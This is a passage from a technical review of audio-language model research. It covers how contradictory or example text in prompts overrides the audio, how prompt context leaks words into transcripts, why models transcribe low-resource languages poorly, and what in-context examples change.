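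Qwen-Audio-Chat answered 87.8% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, but only 1.7% when given a contradictory description. Qwen2-Audio fell from 87.5% to 1.5%. Unrelated descriptions had much less effect, leaving Qwen-Audio-Chat at 87.9% and Qwen2-Audio at 75.5%. The models were therefore basing their answers on the contradictory descriptions, rather than just being distracted by extra text.

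The study's main measure is the Text Influence Rate. For contradictory descriptions, the published values fit this formula:

Text Influence Rate = answers that change from right to wrong / answers that were right from the audio alone

Both models had a rate of 98.3%. The paper's formula divides by all the samples instead, but that can't produce these values because Qwen-Audio-Chat initially got only 87.8% of the questions right, so at most 87.8% of all its answers could change from right to wrong.

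Six of the seven models scored 0.1% or less on emotions when given contradictory descriptions. Audio-Flamingo2 was most resistant on question answering, where its score fell from 68.0% to 35.3%, but on vocal sounds its score fell from 30.0% to 1.3%.

### When trusting the text is reasonable

These prompts present the text as a description of the recording. A model that follows the text may be relying on a source that is usually right, which can be sensible.

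A simple calculation shows when it is sensible. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, the model's answer from the audio is right with probability p and the description is right with probability q, independently of each other. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the description are

q(1 − p) : p(1 − q)

Relying on the description is better only if q is greater than p. For Qwen2-Audio, p is about 0.875 on the sound questions, so the description would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time. The model has no reason to trust the description that much when the prompt warns of inaccurate and irrelevant descriptions.

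Relying on the text is easier to defend for emotion recognition, because Qwen2-Audio identified only 41.8% of emotions correctly from the audio alone. Even a fairly unreliable description could be more accurate than that.

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) uses a design that leaves much less room for this defence. Its test, ALME, has 57,602 items in eight languages. Each item has a natural recording of a sentence, a transcript with one detail changed, and a question with two possible answers. In one item, the speaker says "his three daughters", the transcript has "his two daughters", and the question asks how many daughters there are. The prompt says that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from what it hears. An answer of "two" therefore goes against the instruction.

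Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the altered transcript in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2%, Ultravox in 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%. Both commercial models are now several generations old.

Models that are bad at following instructions in general could also produce such rates. To check this, Billa replaced the recording with a machine transcript of it and kept the same warnings, so the models had to choose between two conflicting texts. Gemini followed the wrong text in only 1.6% of cases, and GPT-4o in 0.9%. Gemini also answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the audio alone, so it had usually decoded the details it got wrong when the prompt contradicted them. This is less clear for Qwen2-Audio, which answered 77.9% correctly where guessing scores 50%.

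The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Billa tried four versions with Gemini on the English and Japanese items:

| What the prompt said | Answers that followed the altered transcript |
|---|---|
| The transcript may be incorrect, so answer from what you hear | 19.0% |
| The transcript has been deliberately corrupted | 3.8% |
| Ignore the transcript completely | 7.9% |
| Transcribe the recording, then answer from your transcription | 33.0% |

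Billa concludes that transcribing first makes the model rely more on text. The result could have another explanation, because the standard instructions asked for a structured reply that began with the answer. Unless Billa changed this format, the model had no place to write a transcript before answering.

Telling the model that the text was corrupted worked best, but this remedy doesn't suit few-shot transcription, because the model is supposed to rely on the examples.

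### Newer models

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Text Following* that newer models still follow contradictory text. They took items from MCR-BENCH and the English part of ALME and ran each one twice with the same recording, once with the contradictory text and once without it. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the audio.

| Model | Sound questions, no added text | Sound questions, contradictory text | Speech questions, no added text | Speech questions, contradictory text |
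|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 88.0 | 3.5 | 96.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 91.0 | 30.0 | 98.5 | 43.0 |
| Voxtral-Small | 72.0 | 2.0 | 96.5 | 28.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 81.0 | 9.5 | 92.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 93.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 25.0 |

Of all the models, Qwen3-Omni followed the audio most often on the sound questions but least often on the speech questions, so a model that resists one kind of contradictory text doesn't necessarily resist another.

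In 64.1% of items across all four tasks, the model gave the audio's answer a higher probability than the text's answer when the text was absent, and a lower one when it was present. Gao and colleagues then tested items with this reversal by copying one internal state, at the last position before the answer, from the run without the text into the run with it. This restored the audio's answer in 81% of cases on average. The models had extracted the necessary information from the audio, and the text changed the outcome close to the point where they chose an answer. However, the sample prompt in the paper has no warning about the text, so following the text may sometimes have been reasonable.

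The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, but Banerjee and colleagues also tested a 2026 model, Nvidia's Audex, on emotion, speaker identity and sarcasm. When the text and audio conflicted, Audex followed the text in 98.7% of cases for emotion and 96.4% for speaker identity, but only 34.4% for sarcasm. Speech in the recording itself can also mislead models. *One Waveform, Two Stories* (Wang, Li and Yoshino, 2026) reports that five recent open models identified background sounds 25 to 47 percentage points less accurately when a voice in the recording contradicted the sound than when it agreed.

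### Tracing the conflict inside two models

In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho and colleagues looked for the components that determine the outcome of such conflicts in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They adapted ALME by generating synthetic speech for both versions of each sentence, so that either "three times" or "two times" could be in the recording, with the other in the text. They also varied whether the text or the recording came first. Overall, a model would follow each source half the time if it had no preference, but also if its answers were random.

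Qwen2-Audio followed the text in about 70% of cases when the text came last, and in about half when the recording did. Ultravox favoured the text in 56% to 66% of cases, whichever came last. The prompt labelled the text "Transcript" and asked for an answer based on the inputs, without warning that they might conflict. The deference objection therefore applies fully to these rates, but less to the question of which components produce them.

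The researchers then gave the models only text or only audio. For each attention head and neuron, they estimated how much the score gap between the two answers depended on it. They grouped the highest-ranked components into one set for text and one for audio. To check a set, they kept it intact and replaced the activity of all other components with activity from the altered sentence. The top 20% of components preserved at least 80% of the score gap in Qwen2-Audio, and the top 10% did so in Ultravox.

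At the positions that hold the sentence, the sets of components for text and audio barely overlapped in Qwen2-Audio but overlapped by more than 40% in Ultravox. At the positions of the question and the answer, the overlap was 54% to 89% in both models, and the researchers could swap text components for audio components with little loss. The models thus process text and audio through partly separate components at first, then through largely shared ones, where the two sources compete.

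When the text and audio conflicted, disabling the text components made both models mostly follow the audio, and disabling the audio components generally made them follow the text. On questions about adjectives, for instance, disabling the audio components reduced the share of answers that followed the audio from 33% to 13% in Qwen2-Audio and from 37% to 4% in Ultravox. With both sets disabled, Qwen2-Audio followed the audio in 45% to 55% of cases and Ultravox in 35% to 44%, so other parts of Ultravox also favour text.

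Cho and colleagues conclude that the text components actively suppress the audio. A simpler explanation is that disabling those components removes much of the information in the text, which would lead the model to follow the audio more often even if nothing had suppressed it.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the audio's influence through back-patching, which copies the audio's internal representation from a late layer into an earlier one and runs the model again from there. This raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 30% to 46% in Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 48% in Ultravox, averaged over eight languages. With natural voices, the gains were 13 percentage points in Qwen2-Audio and 2 in Ultravox.

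These gains depend on the choice of layers. Cho and colleagues selected the best layers for each language and type of question. When they used the same pair of layers throughout, Qwen2-Audio improved by only 6 points on average and got 4 points worse in English. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the English test on 300 items with the published layers but a different synthetic voice. The share of answers that followed the audio rose only from 20.7% to 21.3%, because back-patching corrected 14 answers but made 12 others wrong. They attribute the small gain to the method's sensitivity to its settings, not to an error in the original result.

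### How the bias varies by language

Cho and colleagues tested the same eight languages as Billa, and two of the same models. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the text. Cho and colleagues' figures are averages over the different arrangements of text and recording.

| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Billa) | GPT-4o (Billa) | Ultravox (Billa) | Ultravox (Cho) | Qwen2-Audio (Billa) | Qwen2-Audio (Cho) |
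|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.1 | 11.3 | 39.2 | 57.2 | 69.2 | 56.6 |
| German | 11.3 | 13.6 | 48.5 | 58.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| French | 12.6 | 19.8 | 47.7 | 58.2 | 71.0 | 55.7 |
| Italian | 8.9 | 21.4 | 40.1 | 60.9 | 70.4 | 57.6 |
| Portuguese | 10.3 | 21.9 | 49.4 | 59.0 | 71.5 | 56.8 |
| Arabic | 19.9 | 25.1 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 50.4 | 68.2 |
| Japanese | 30.2 | 30.2 | 55.1 | 65.7 | 51.8 | 60.3 |
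| Chinese | 31.8 | 42.8 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 56.2 | 59.2 |

Gemini, GPT-4o and Ultravox followed the text more often in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese than in the European languages. Qwen2-Audio didn't show this pattern. It followed the text least often in Arabic in Billa's test, but most often in Arabic in the test by Cho and colleagues. Synthetic speech probably doesn't explain the difference between the tests, because Billa also ran the Arabic items with synthetic voices and got the same rate, 50.4%. The warning in Billa's prompt, the order of the inputs and the format of the answers remain possible causes.

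None of the eight languages is low-resource. The pattern from English to Chinese may not extend to languages with far less data, because the order of the languages changed with the test for Qwen2-Audio.

### A prompt word in place of a spoken word

Among transcription experiments, the closest measured effect to example copying comes from privacy research. Companies often add background text to a prompt, such as an agenda or a list of names, so that the model spells unusual words correctly. Züfle and Niehues (2026) studied how this text can put the wrong word in a transcript in *When Helpful Context Leaks*. In their illustration, a speaker says "Texas" while the prompt mentions a confidential project called "Nexus". The model writes "Nexus", which reveals the project to anyone who reads the transcript.

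To measure the effect, they took names from three collections of English speech and searched a pronouncing dictionary for words that differ from them by one or two speech sounds. Both words had to begin with the same sound, a rule that "Texas" and "Nexus" would fail. This produced 679 pairs, of which 604 differ by a single sound. A language model wrote a sentence around each sound-alike word, and the researchers put either the word alone or the sentence in the prompt, sometimes among unrelated filler sentences. They then calculated

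leakage rate = times the model writes the prompt's word instead / times the speaker says the original word

The tests used Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni. The unmodified models made more errors in the rest of the transcript when given added context, so Züfle and Niehues first trained them on 1,128 recordings with helpful context. After that, the error rate for the other words stayed at about 9%. This training may have increased the models' reliance on the prompt, although the unmodified models leaked in a similar pattern.

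The paper plots the leakage rates in charts and describes the effects in words, without percentages:

| Setup | Leakage |
|---|---|
| No context in the prompt | None |
| The sound-alike word alone in the prompt | Some |
| A sentence that contains the word | More than with the word alone |
| That sentence among four or nine others | About the same as with one sentence |
| Context in the prompt, after fine-tuning on speech with the sound-alike word | Substantially more in every condition |
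| The spoken word added to the prompt as well | Much less, though the reduction is smaller after that fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on the specialist vocabulary, with no context in the prompt | Near zero |

Both mitigations have practical drawbacks. Adding the spoken word to the prompt requires knowing what the speaker will say. Fine-tuning without context also kept accuracy on specialist words high, but Züfle and Niehues consider it unrealistic for most users because it is expensive, new terms require more training, and the model may need the context for other tasks.

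Leakage was higher when the sentence in the prompt closely resembled the spoken one, especially in the models with the additional fine-tuning. This could matter for few-shot transcription, where methods such as TICL choose examples whose wording resembles the target's. Wrong context also affects some systems more than others. In *IndicContextEval* (2026), a test in eight Indian languages, GPT-4o Transcribe made about as many errors with deliberately wrong context as with none.

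A prompt needs less influence to cause leakage than to make the model copy an unrelated sentence. "Texas" and "Nexus" sound similar, so the audio gives only weak evidence for one over the other. If the audio makes "Texas" 20 times as likely as "Nexus", the model will still prefer "Nexus" when the prompt text makes it more than 20 times as likely as "Texas". An unrelated example matches the recording much less well, so the prompt has to outweigh much stronger evidence. In a low-resource language, a model that represents the sounds poorly may treat many more words as sound-alikes. Leakage would then affect more of the transcript, but Züfle and Niehues tested only English.

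### From answers to transcripts

Results on emotion labels are the weakest guide to transcription, because models often identify emotions badly from audio alone and can choose a label without working out the words. Questions about spoken details are closer to transcription, since the model has to decode at least part of the sentence.

The role of the text also differs. A description or supposed transcript is presented as information about the target audio, and a user may want the model to take it into account. An in-context example is not, so copying it can't be excused as relying on information about the recording. A model that does rely on such information won't necessarily copy examples.

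In this respect, prompt examples resemble the unrelated descriptions in MCR-BENCH more than the contradictory ones, and the unrelated descriptions did far less harm. However, they rarely contained a usable answer, whereas an example transcript always contains text the model could output.

Output length also affects how often a model follows the prompt text instead of the audio. Answering a two-choice question takes a single decision, which one misleading phrase can determine. When a model transcribes speech, it makes a decision at every token, so the audio has many more chances to prevent a copy, but each copied word also makes the next one more likely. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the rate at which a model follows text on questions can't be converted into the rate at which it copies prompt examples when transcribing.

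## Why the audio counts for less in low-resource languages

In the experiments on conflicting text, models often decoded the recording correctly and still followed the text. In a low-resource language, the model may also get less information from the recording. Speech passes through the encoder, the adapter and the decoder, and the model must also identify which language to write. A weakness at any of these steps can lower the audio gain of the true transcript, so that a copied example scores higher than the transcript. The transcription studies below used no in-context examples, so they could not detect example copying, but they show how well models transcribe unfamiliar languages and, in some cases, which part of the model causes the errors.

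### Error rates in 50 low-resource languages

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested 28 open speech models on 50 low-resource languages in 11 writing systems. The test set has 25 clips per language, about two and a half hours in total. The paper reports each model's average character error rate (CER) across the 50 languages, with each language weighted equally. Each clip's CER was capped at 100% because a few repetition loops would otherwise dominate the average. Without the cap, VibeVoice-ASR's average CER rises from 84.9% to 135.2%.

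The table shows some of the results for models as downloaded, before any fine-tuning on these languages.

| Model | Type | CER |
|---|---|---|
| omniASR LLM 1B | Recogniser with a language model as decoder, built for over 1,600 languages | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | General assistant | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | General assistant | 43.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder recogniser | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Recogniser with a language model as decoder | 59.3% |
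| Gemma 4 12B | General assistant without an audio encoder | 72.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | Recogniser with a language model as decoder | 84.9% |

Much of omniASR's lead comes from training on these languages. Twelve of the 50 are on no developer's list of supported languages, and every model had a CER of at least 46% on those twelve. The CTC version of omniASR scored 46.5% on them and 22.9% on the other 38. After Zolkepli fine-tuned 24 models on all 50 languages, the typical model scored only about two percentage points worse on the twelve than on the rest, which suggests that they are not much harder in themselves.

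Some outputs had no visible connection to the recording. For example, Whisper large-v3 transcribed a Bible passage in Khasi, a language of north-east India, as a Malay sentence thanking viewers for watching. The sentence is a stock phrase from training, not a copied example, but one would expect such output when the audio has little influence and the decoder writes text that is likely regardless of the recording.

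### Sound contrasts the encoder has not learned

Each language uses certain differences in sound to tell words apart. In Archi, an endangered language of Daghestan, a "k" made with a sharp burst of air while the vocal cords are closed (an ejective) is a different consonant from a plain "k". If an encoder produces the same vectors for both, the adapter and decoder cannot use the audio to distinguish two words that differ only in that sound, so the model's choice between them depends on the rest of the prompt.

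In *Hard to Be Heard*, Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026) measured how well models recognise each sound of Archi and of Rutul, a related language. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every occurrence of a sound and never writes it where it does not occur. A CTC recogniser trained on phonetic transcripts of other languages averaged 0.31 on Archi's plain consonants and zero on its ejectives. This recogniser has no language model, so its errors must come from its encoder or from the single layer that turns the encoder's vectors into symbols. After fine-tuning on 45 minutes of Archi, it scored 0.88 on plain consonants and 0.85 on ejectives.

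Scores depended strongly on how often a sound occurred in the training recordings. They were near zero for the rarest sounds, rose steeply at around 40 occurrences in Archi and 125 in Rutul, and then levelled off. Akavarapu and colleagues conclude that scarce data explains many errors that researchers have attributed to the sounds' complexity.

An encoder can still carry far more information about an unfamiliar language than the rest of the model can use. Zolkepli showed this by fine-tuning Qwen3-ASR 0.6B on up to 1,000 clips per language while keeping one half of the model fixed.

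| Parts of Qwen3-ASR 0.6B that changed in training | CER |
|---|---|
| None (as downloaded) | 60.9% |
| Everything except the encoder | 21.0% |
| Everything except the decoder | 19.6% |
| Everything | 18.2% |

With its original encoder, the model still achieved more than nine-tenths of the full improvement. The encoder's vectors therefore already contained most of the necessary information, although the developers list only one of the 50 languages as supported. Training the encoder to suit the original decoder worked about as well. The high initial error rate came mainly from a poor match between the encoder and decoder, which training either one could largely correct.

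This result does not hold for every design. When Zolkepli placed a single new output layer on the fixed encoder of w2v-BERT, another speech model, the CER stayed at 77.6%. Unlike a full decoder, which can draw on the whole recording at each step, the single layer could not extract the letters from the vectors.

In phone recognition, a model writes speech in phonetic symbols, which removes the problem of spelling. *mPhonBench* (Keller and Glavaš, 2026) tested models on phonology in 58 languages, including tasks with single spoken words. The best audio-language models were competitive with specialised phone recognisers, and larger models were not consistently better, which suggests that training matters more than size. On written tasks, such as predicting a word's pronunciation from its spelling, models did worse in underrepresented languages, and adding a few examples to the prompt closed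 only part of the gap.

The benchmark *PRiSM* (2026) found that specialised phone recognisers still outperformed audio-language models and that training on varied languages was key to good results. It appeared nine months before mPhonBench, so newer models may explain some of the disagreement between the two. Phone recognition also does not test an audio-language model's encoder alone, because the decoder still has to write the symbols.

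### An adapter trained on other languages

*Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios* tests the effect of the adapter separately from the rest of the model. Fong and colleagues connected Whisper's encoder to EuroLLM, a small multilingual language model, and trained only the adapter between them. They chose Italian because the encoder and EuroLLM already handle it well, then limited how much Italian speech they used to train the adapter. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers.

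| Italian training speech | New adapter | Adapter first trained on 200 hours of Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| 15 hours | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| 100 hours | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| 200 hours | 6.4% | 6.4% |

A new adapter needed between 100 and 200 hours of speech, far more than most low-resource languages have, to match the 7.1% that Whisper scored on its own. With only ten hours, training the adapter on Spanish first removed more than a third of the errors, so much of what an adapter learns carries over to a related language. Fong and colleagues found the same in Galician, where ten hours gave a WER of 18.6% with a new adapter and 13.3% with one first trained on English, Spanish and Italian.

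A finished audio-language model already has a trained adapter, which may be good enough for an unfamiliar language. Zolkepli fine-tuned the speech recogniser Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B with and without updating its adapter, and the CER differed by at most 0.2 points, no more than between two runs with different random starting points. However, the encoder and decoder could adjust to the fixed adapter during this training. Few-shot prompting changes none of the weights, and neither study measured how much an existing adapter loses in an unfamiliar language when the encoder and decoder are also fixed.

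### Unfamiliar spelling in the decoder

An unfamiliar script can take very many tokens to write. Zolkepli let models write up to 40 tokens plus 30 for each second of audio, or 340 for a ten-second clip. With Whisper's tokeniser, the correct transcripts of 17 of the 25 Tibetan clips and 12 of the 25 Lao clips exceeded this limit.

The decoder gives low probability to words it has rarely seen, and this is a greater difficulty than the number of tokens in the transcript. A large number of tokens does not in itself make a transcript improbable, because the later bytes of a character are often easy to predict from the first.

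The evidence that spelling causes errors is mixed. After fine-tuning, Whisper large-v3 was 7 to 16 points behind the typical CTC model in Burmese, Tibetan and Lao. Doubling the output allowed per second of audio recovered at most four of those points, so cut-off transcripts explain only part of the gap. But Qwen3-ASR's original decoder learned to write the 50 languages fairly well once the encoder had adapted to it, so a decoder can learn unfamiliar spelling.

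Zolkepli tested two versions of omniASR with the same pretrained encoder, one with a CTC output layer and one with a language model as decoder. Their character error rates (CERs) were almost equal, at 28.5% and 27.8%, but the language model lowered the word error rate (WER) from 63.1% to 56.4%. The language model apparently helped more with forming whole words than with identifying individual letters.

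In *Speech LLMs in Low-Resource Scenarios*, replacing the language model EuroLLM with Salamandra raised the WER after ten hours of training from 14.0% to 33.6%. The choice of decoder can matter a great deal when speech is scarce. But both language models had learned Italian, so this result does not show the effect of too little text. To show that effect, a study would have to vary how much text the decoder had learned from while keeping the speech training the same, and none of these studies did.

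### Transcribing in the wrong language

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, asked five models to identify which of 15 African languages a speaker was using and to transcribe the speech. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni named the right language 2% to 4% of the time, below the 7% expected from guessing. Gemma 3n did moderately well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect. The open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n, had word error rates from about 85% to more than 100%, while Gemini's was much lower. The models that failed to identify the languages also failed to transcribe them, but this does not show that one failure caused the other.

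A model can also name the wrong language and still transcribe most of the words correctly. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) reports that Phi-4-Multimodal labelled 57% of Portuguese recordings as English, yet its WER for Portuguese in the same collection was 31%. Models can also misidentify a language they know well. In one collection, where people read from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, Gemma 3n wrote Russian text for 19% of the English recordings. Elobaid attributes this to the mention of Saint Petersburg.

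Adding the language's name to the prompt isolates this problem better, because the recordings and the model's weights stay the same. When Zolkepli did this for the 50 languages, the CER changed as follows:

| Model | Language not named | Language named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 52.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 60.9% | 51.5% |

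Naming the language removed about a sixth of the errors in the two smaller Gemma models, so most of their errors had other causes. Qwen3-ASR improved mainly because it used the right script more often. With the name, it used Latin letters for 93% of the clips in languages written with them, up from 82%. A transcript in the wrong script can have a character error rate near 100% even if the model recognised every sound, so naming the language can lower the error rate without improving how the model decodes speech.

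Gemma 4 12B transcribed English, Spanish, French and German well, with a CER of 2.2%, but it wrote Finnish as Arabic or Spanish and Gujarati in the script used for Hindi. It has no audio encoder and passes pieces of the waveform almost directly to the language model. The smaller versions, which have an encoder, did much better on the 50 languages, but they also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

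Telling a model which language to transcribe can also increase its errors. On a test of Malaysian speech, Whisper large-v3 had a character error rate of 8.9% when it detected the language itself and 14.9% when Zolkepli set it to Malay. With the language set, it translated the English that speakers had mixed in.

### What changed between Gemma 3n and Gemma 4

*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of Google's Gemma on three Ghanaian languages. The test used 50 clips of Bible readings and 50 clips about adolescent health in each language, with a short prompt that did not name the language. For comparison, the study also tested a dedicated recogniser fine-tuned on each language. The table gives the character error rate (CER).

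| Language and recordings | Gemma 3n | Gemma 4 | Dedicated recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi, Bible | 326.2% | 49.2% | 17.0% |
| Twi, health | 75.6% | 44.3% | 20.9% |
| Ewe, Bible | 199.1% | 47.2% | 17.9% |
| Ewe, health | 59.7% | 50.1% | 18.9% |
| Dagbani, Bible | 240.3% | 51.2% | 25.2% |
| Dagbani, health | 93.0% | 55.4% | 19.5% |

The drop in CER from 326% to 49% in Twi exaggerates how much better Gemma 4 decodes the language. Moore and colleagues did not cap the error rates, so much of the improvement on the Bible readings came from Gemma 4 no longer writing far more text than the speaker said. On the health recordings, where Gemma 3n's CER was already below 100%, Gemma 4's was 10 to 38 points lower.

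Moore and colleagues call Gemma 4 a competitive zero-shot baseline. It is clearly better than Gemma 3n, but it still gets nearly every word wrong, with a word error rate of 93% to 99%, compared with 54% to 75% for the dedicated recognisers. Its character error rate is close to the 45% to 65% those recognisers scored on Ghanaian languages they weren't trained on. A system can apparently reach a similar rate by writing down approximate sounds without knowing the language.

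These results weaken any claim that audio-language models in general can't handle a particular language. A poor result applies to a particular model, prompt and set of recordings. Someone who tested only Gemma 3n on the Bible readings might have concluded that its Twi transcripts had nothing to do with the audio, but this was no longer true of the next generation. In Afri-MCQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in languages where smaller open models failed, so the choice of model can matter as much as when it was released.

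Fine-tuning results are another reason to be cautious about such claims. The best of Zolkepli's fine-tuned models reached a CER of 11.7% in the twelve languages that no developer lists, so these languages can be transcribed. Still, even the best system across all 50 languages had a WER of 34.4%, which is good enough for a draft but not for a finished transcript.

Newer models may copy prompt examples less if they decode unfamiliar speech better, but none of these studies tested this. A model with a lower zero-shot error rate than its predecessor won't necessarily copy less, because the prompt text can also influence it more.

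### Too little speech, too little text or unfamiliar recordings

A high error rate in a low-resource language has at least three possible explanations, which predict different results on other tests. If a model has learned from too little speech, it should handle the language better in writing than in recordings. If it has learned from too little text, it should do badly in writing too. If the recordings are unlike its training audio, it should do better on recordings of the same language that are more like that audio.

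Tonja and colleagues included written tests that help separate the first two explanations. In one, models had to classify a sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | English text | African-language text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78.3% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 81.1% | 34.3% |

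Qwen2.5-Omni did no better than guessing on text in the African languages, so weak knowledge of the written language may have contributed to its poor transcripts. Gemma 3n understood the text better but still transcribed badly, which points more towards a lack of speech in its training data. Qwen2.5-Omni also answered only about 3% of open-ended questions about pictures correctly when the questions were written in these languages, so its similarly low scores on spoken questions are weak evidence of how well it decodes audio.

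The strongest evidence that the cause is a lack of training speech comes from Akavarapu and colleagues, who compared common and rare sounds within the same recordings, so differences in recording quality between languages cannot explain their result. Fine-tuning experiments are harder to interpret because a model trained on transcribed speech learns the language's sounds, its spelling and the characteristics of the recordings together.

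Zolkepli tested the fine-tuned models on FLEURS, a separate collection of read sentences, to find out how much of the gain was specific to the recordings. In the only four languages that allowed a fair comparison, the typical model kept 79% of its improvement, so most of what the models had learned applied to the language more generally.

The type of recording can still have a large effect, even when the language model has seen plenty of text in the language. In the Italian experiment, EuroLLM already knew Italian, but with an adapter trained on 200 hours of Common Voice, the WER was 6.4% on new Common Voice recordings and 13.2% on FLEURS. Whisper alone scored slightly better on FLEURS than on Common Voice, so the FLEURS recordings were not simply harder.

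After fine-tuning, the CER among Zolkepli's 50 languages was about seven points higher for those with shorter training clips than for those with longer ones, and higher by a similar amount for languages with more speakers. The number of training clips had almost no relation to the error rate, but most languages reached the limit of 1,000 clips and so differed little in number. The amount of speech did matter when Zolkepli varied the limit for Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, as the CER was 39.3% with 25 clips per language and 18.2% with 1,000.

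Moore and colleagues show how these explanations can overlap. They fine-tuned Qwen3-ASR 0.6B on about 90,000 samples of Bible speech in the three Ghanaian languages, then tested it on health recordings. The WER fell from 109% to 65% in Ewe, but only from 107% to 95% in Twi and from 99% to 88% in Dagbani. The model had plenty of speech to learn from, so the remaining errors suggest that the health recordings were too different from the Bible speech. But the two sets of recordings differed in vocabulary as well as in speakers and sound, and the study does not separate these effects.

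## What models learn from in-context examples

When a model gets little information from a recording in an unfamiliar language, in-context examples might supply some of what is missing, such as spelling, common words and the speaker's pronunciation. Published results seem to conflict. Examples clearly improve transcripts of accented English, but in another study they improved only the format of the answers. In three endangered languages, examples led models to assign the correct transcript a much higher probability, but usually made the transcripts they generated worse. The studies differ in how closely the examples matched the target, how well the model already knew the language, and whether the researchers measured probabilities or transcripts, and these differences explain much of the conflict.

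### Examples that match the speaker or the sentence

*In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* tested Phi-4-Multimodal on English read aloud by native speakers, non-native speakers and native Spanish speakers living in the United States. The prompts contained up to 12 transcribed recordings (about 50 seconds of speech) from the same speaker or another speaker of the same variety of English. With 12 examples, the word error rate (WER) fell by 1.2 percentage points on average, a relative drop of 19.7%. The average covers only 36 speakers, so one speaker whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0% accounts for about half of the 1.2-point drop.

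A small number of examples often made the transcripts worse. The table gives the WER in percent for non-native speakers in the L2-Arctic collection.

| Number of examples | All non-native speakers | Korean speakers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 3.9 |

The researchers suggest that the model has to adapt to the unfamiliar prompt layout before it can benefit from the examples. That could explain why the error rate rose with one example, but not why the rate for Korean speakers fell to 4.5% with three examples and returned to 14.9% with four. A few outputs with extreme error rates could cause such jumps. If every clip counts equally, a single output with a WER of 1,100% raises the average of 100 clips by 11 points, and the settings let the model write up to 1,200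 tokens per clip. The study does not describe such outputs, which could be copied examples, repetition loops or something else. Putting the word "Transcription:" before each example transcript made the error rates less erratic with fewer than four examples.

Choosing examples by their wording works better than choosing them at random. *TICL* compared several methods on English sentences from Common Voice and found that examples worded like a rough transcript of the target gave the lowest error rates, followed by examples from similar-sounding speakers, then random examples. On a different English collection, using more than about four examples helped little and sometimes made results worse. Pouw and colleagues found that SpiritLM read sentences aloud better when they shared words with the example, but not when they were similar only in meaning.

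In a follow-up to *TICL*, the same researchers took the 300 examples with the most similar wording and kept those whose recordings sounded most like the target. They tested this on children's speech with Phi-4-Multimodal. For sentences that children repeated, the WER was 20.1% without examples, 18.9% with examples chosen by wording alone and 12.2% with examples chosen by both wording and sound. However, selecting by sound also changed which transcripts were in the prompt, so the improvement may not come entirely from the recordings.

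Poorly matched examples can make transcription less accurate even in languages the model supports. *TICL* reports that Phi-4-Multimodal's WER in Spanish rose from 4.3% to 5.6%, and its character error rate (CER) in Chinese from 8.5% to 11.1%, when the model was given four examples chosen by wording. The paper found that many examples in the Chinese prompts did not resemble the target. Some target sentences contained rare words that the rough transcript got wrong, so the search returned unrelated sentences.

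Meng and colleagues separated the effect of the speaker from the effect of the wording. The table gives word error rates (WERs) on L2-Arctic with four examples from the same speaker, using the layout that puts all recordings first.

| Examples in the prompt | Whisper | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 6.7% | 5.5% |
| Random sentences | 6.7% | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Similar to a rough transcript | 6.0% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
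| Similar to the correct transcript | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.1% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal, most of the gain available in practice came from having any examples by the same speaker. Whisper improved at least as much as the other models even though its decoder is not a large language model, so this kind of adaptation does not depend on one. All these models already transcribe English well, so the examples only had to help them adjust to a voice, an accent or a topic.

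### Examples that improve only the format

Examples did much less in an experiment by Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*. They gave six models up to eight examples on four tasks: transcribing speech, recognising emotions, identifying the speaker's gender and answering questions about sounds. The answers also had to follow a format, such as all capitals or a fixed ending, or to include step-by-step reasoning. The researchers removed more of the written instructions at each of three stages:

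| Stage | Written instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Explicit constraint | The task and the required format |
| Implicit constraint | The task only |
| Audio only | None, just recordings paired with correctly formatted answers |

They left the questions about sounds out of the audio-only stage, because nobody can answer a question without seeing it.

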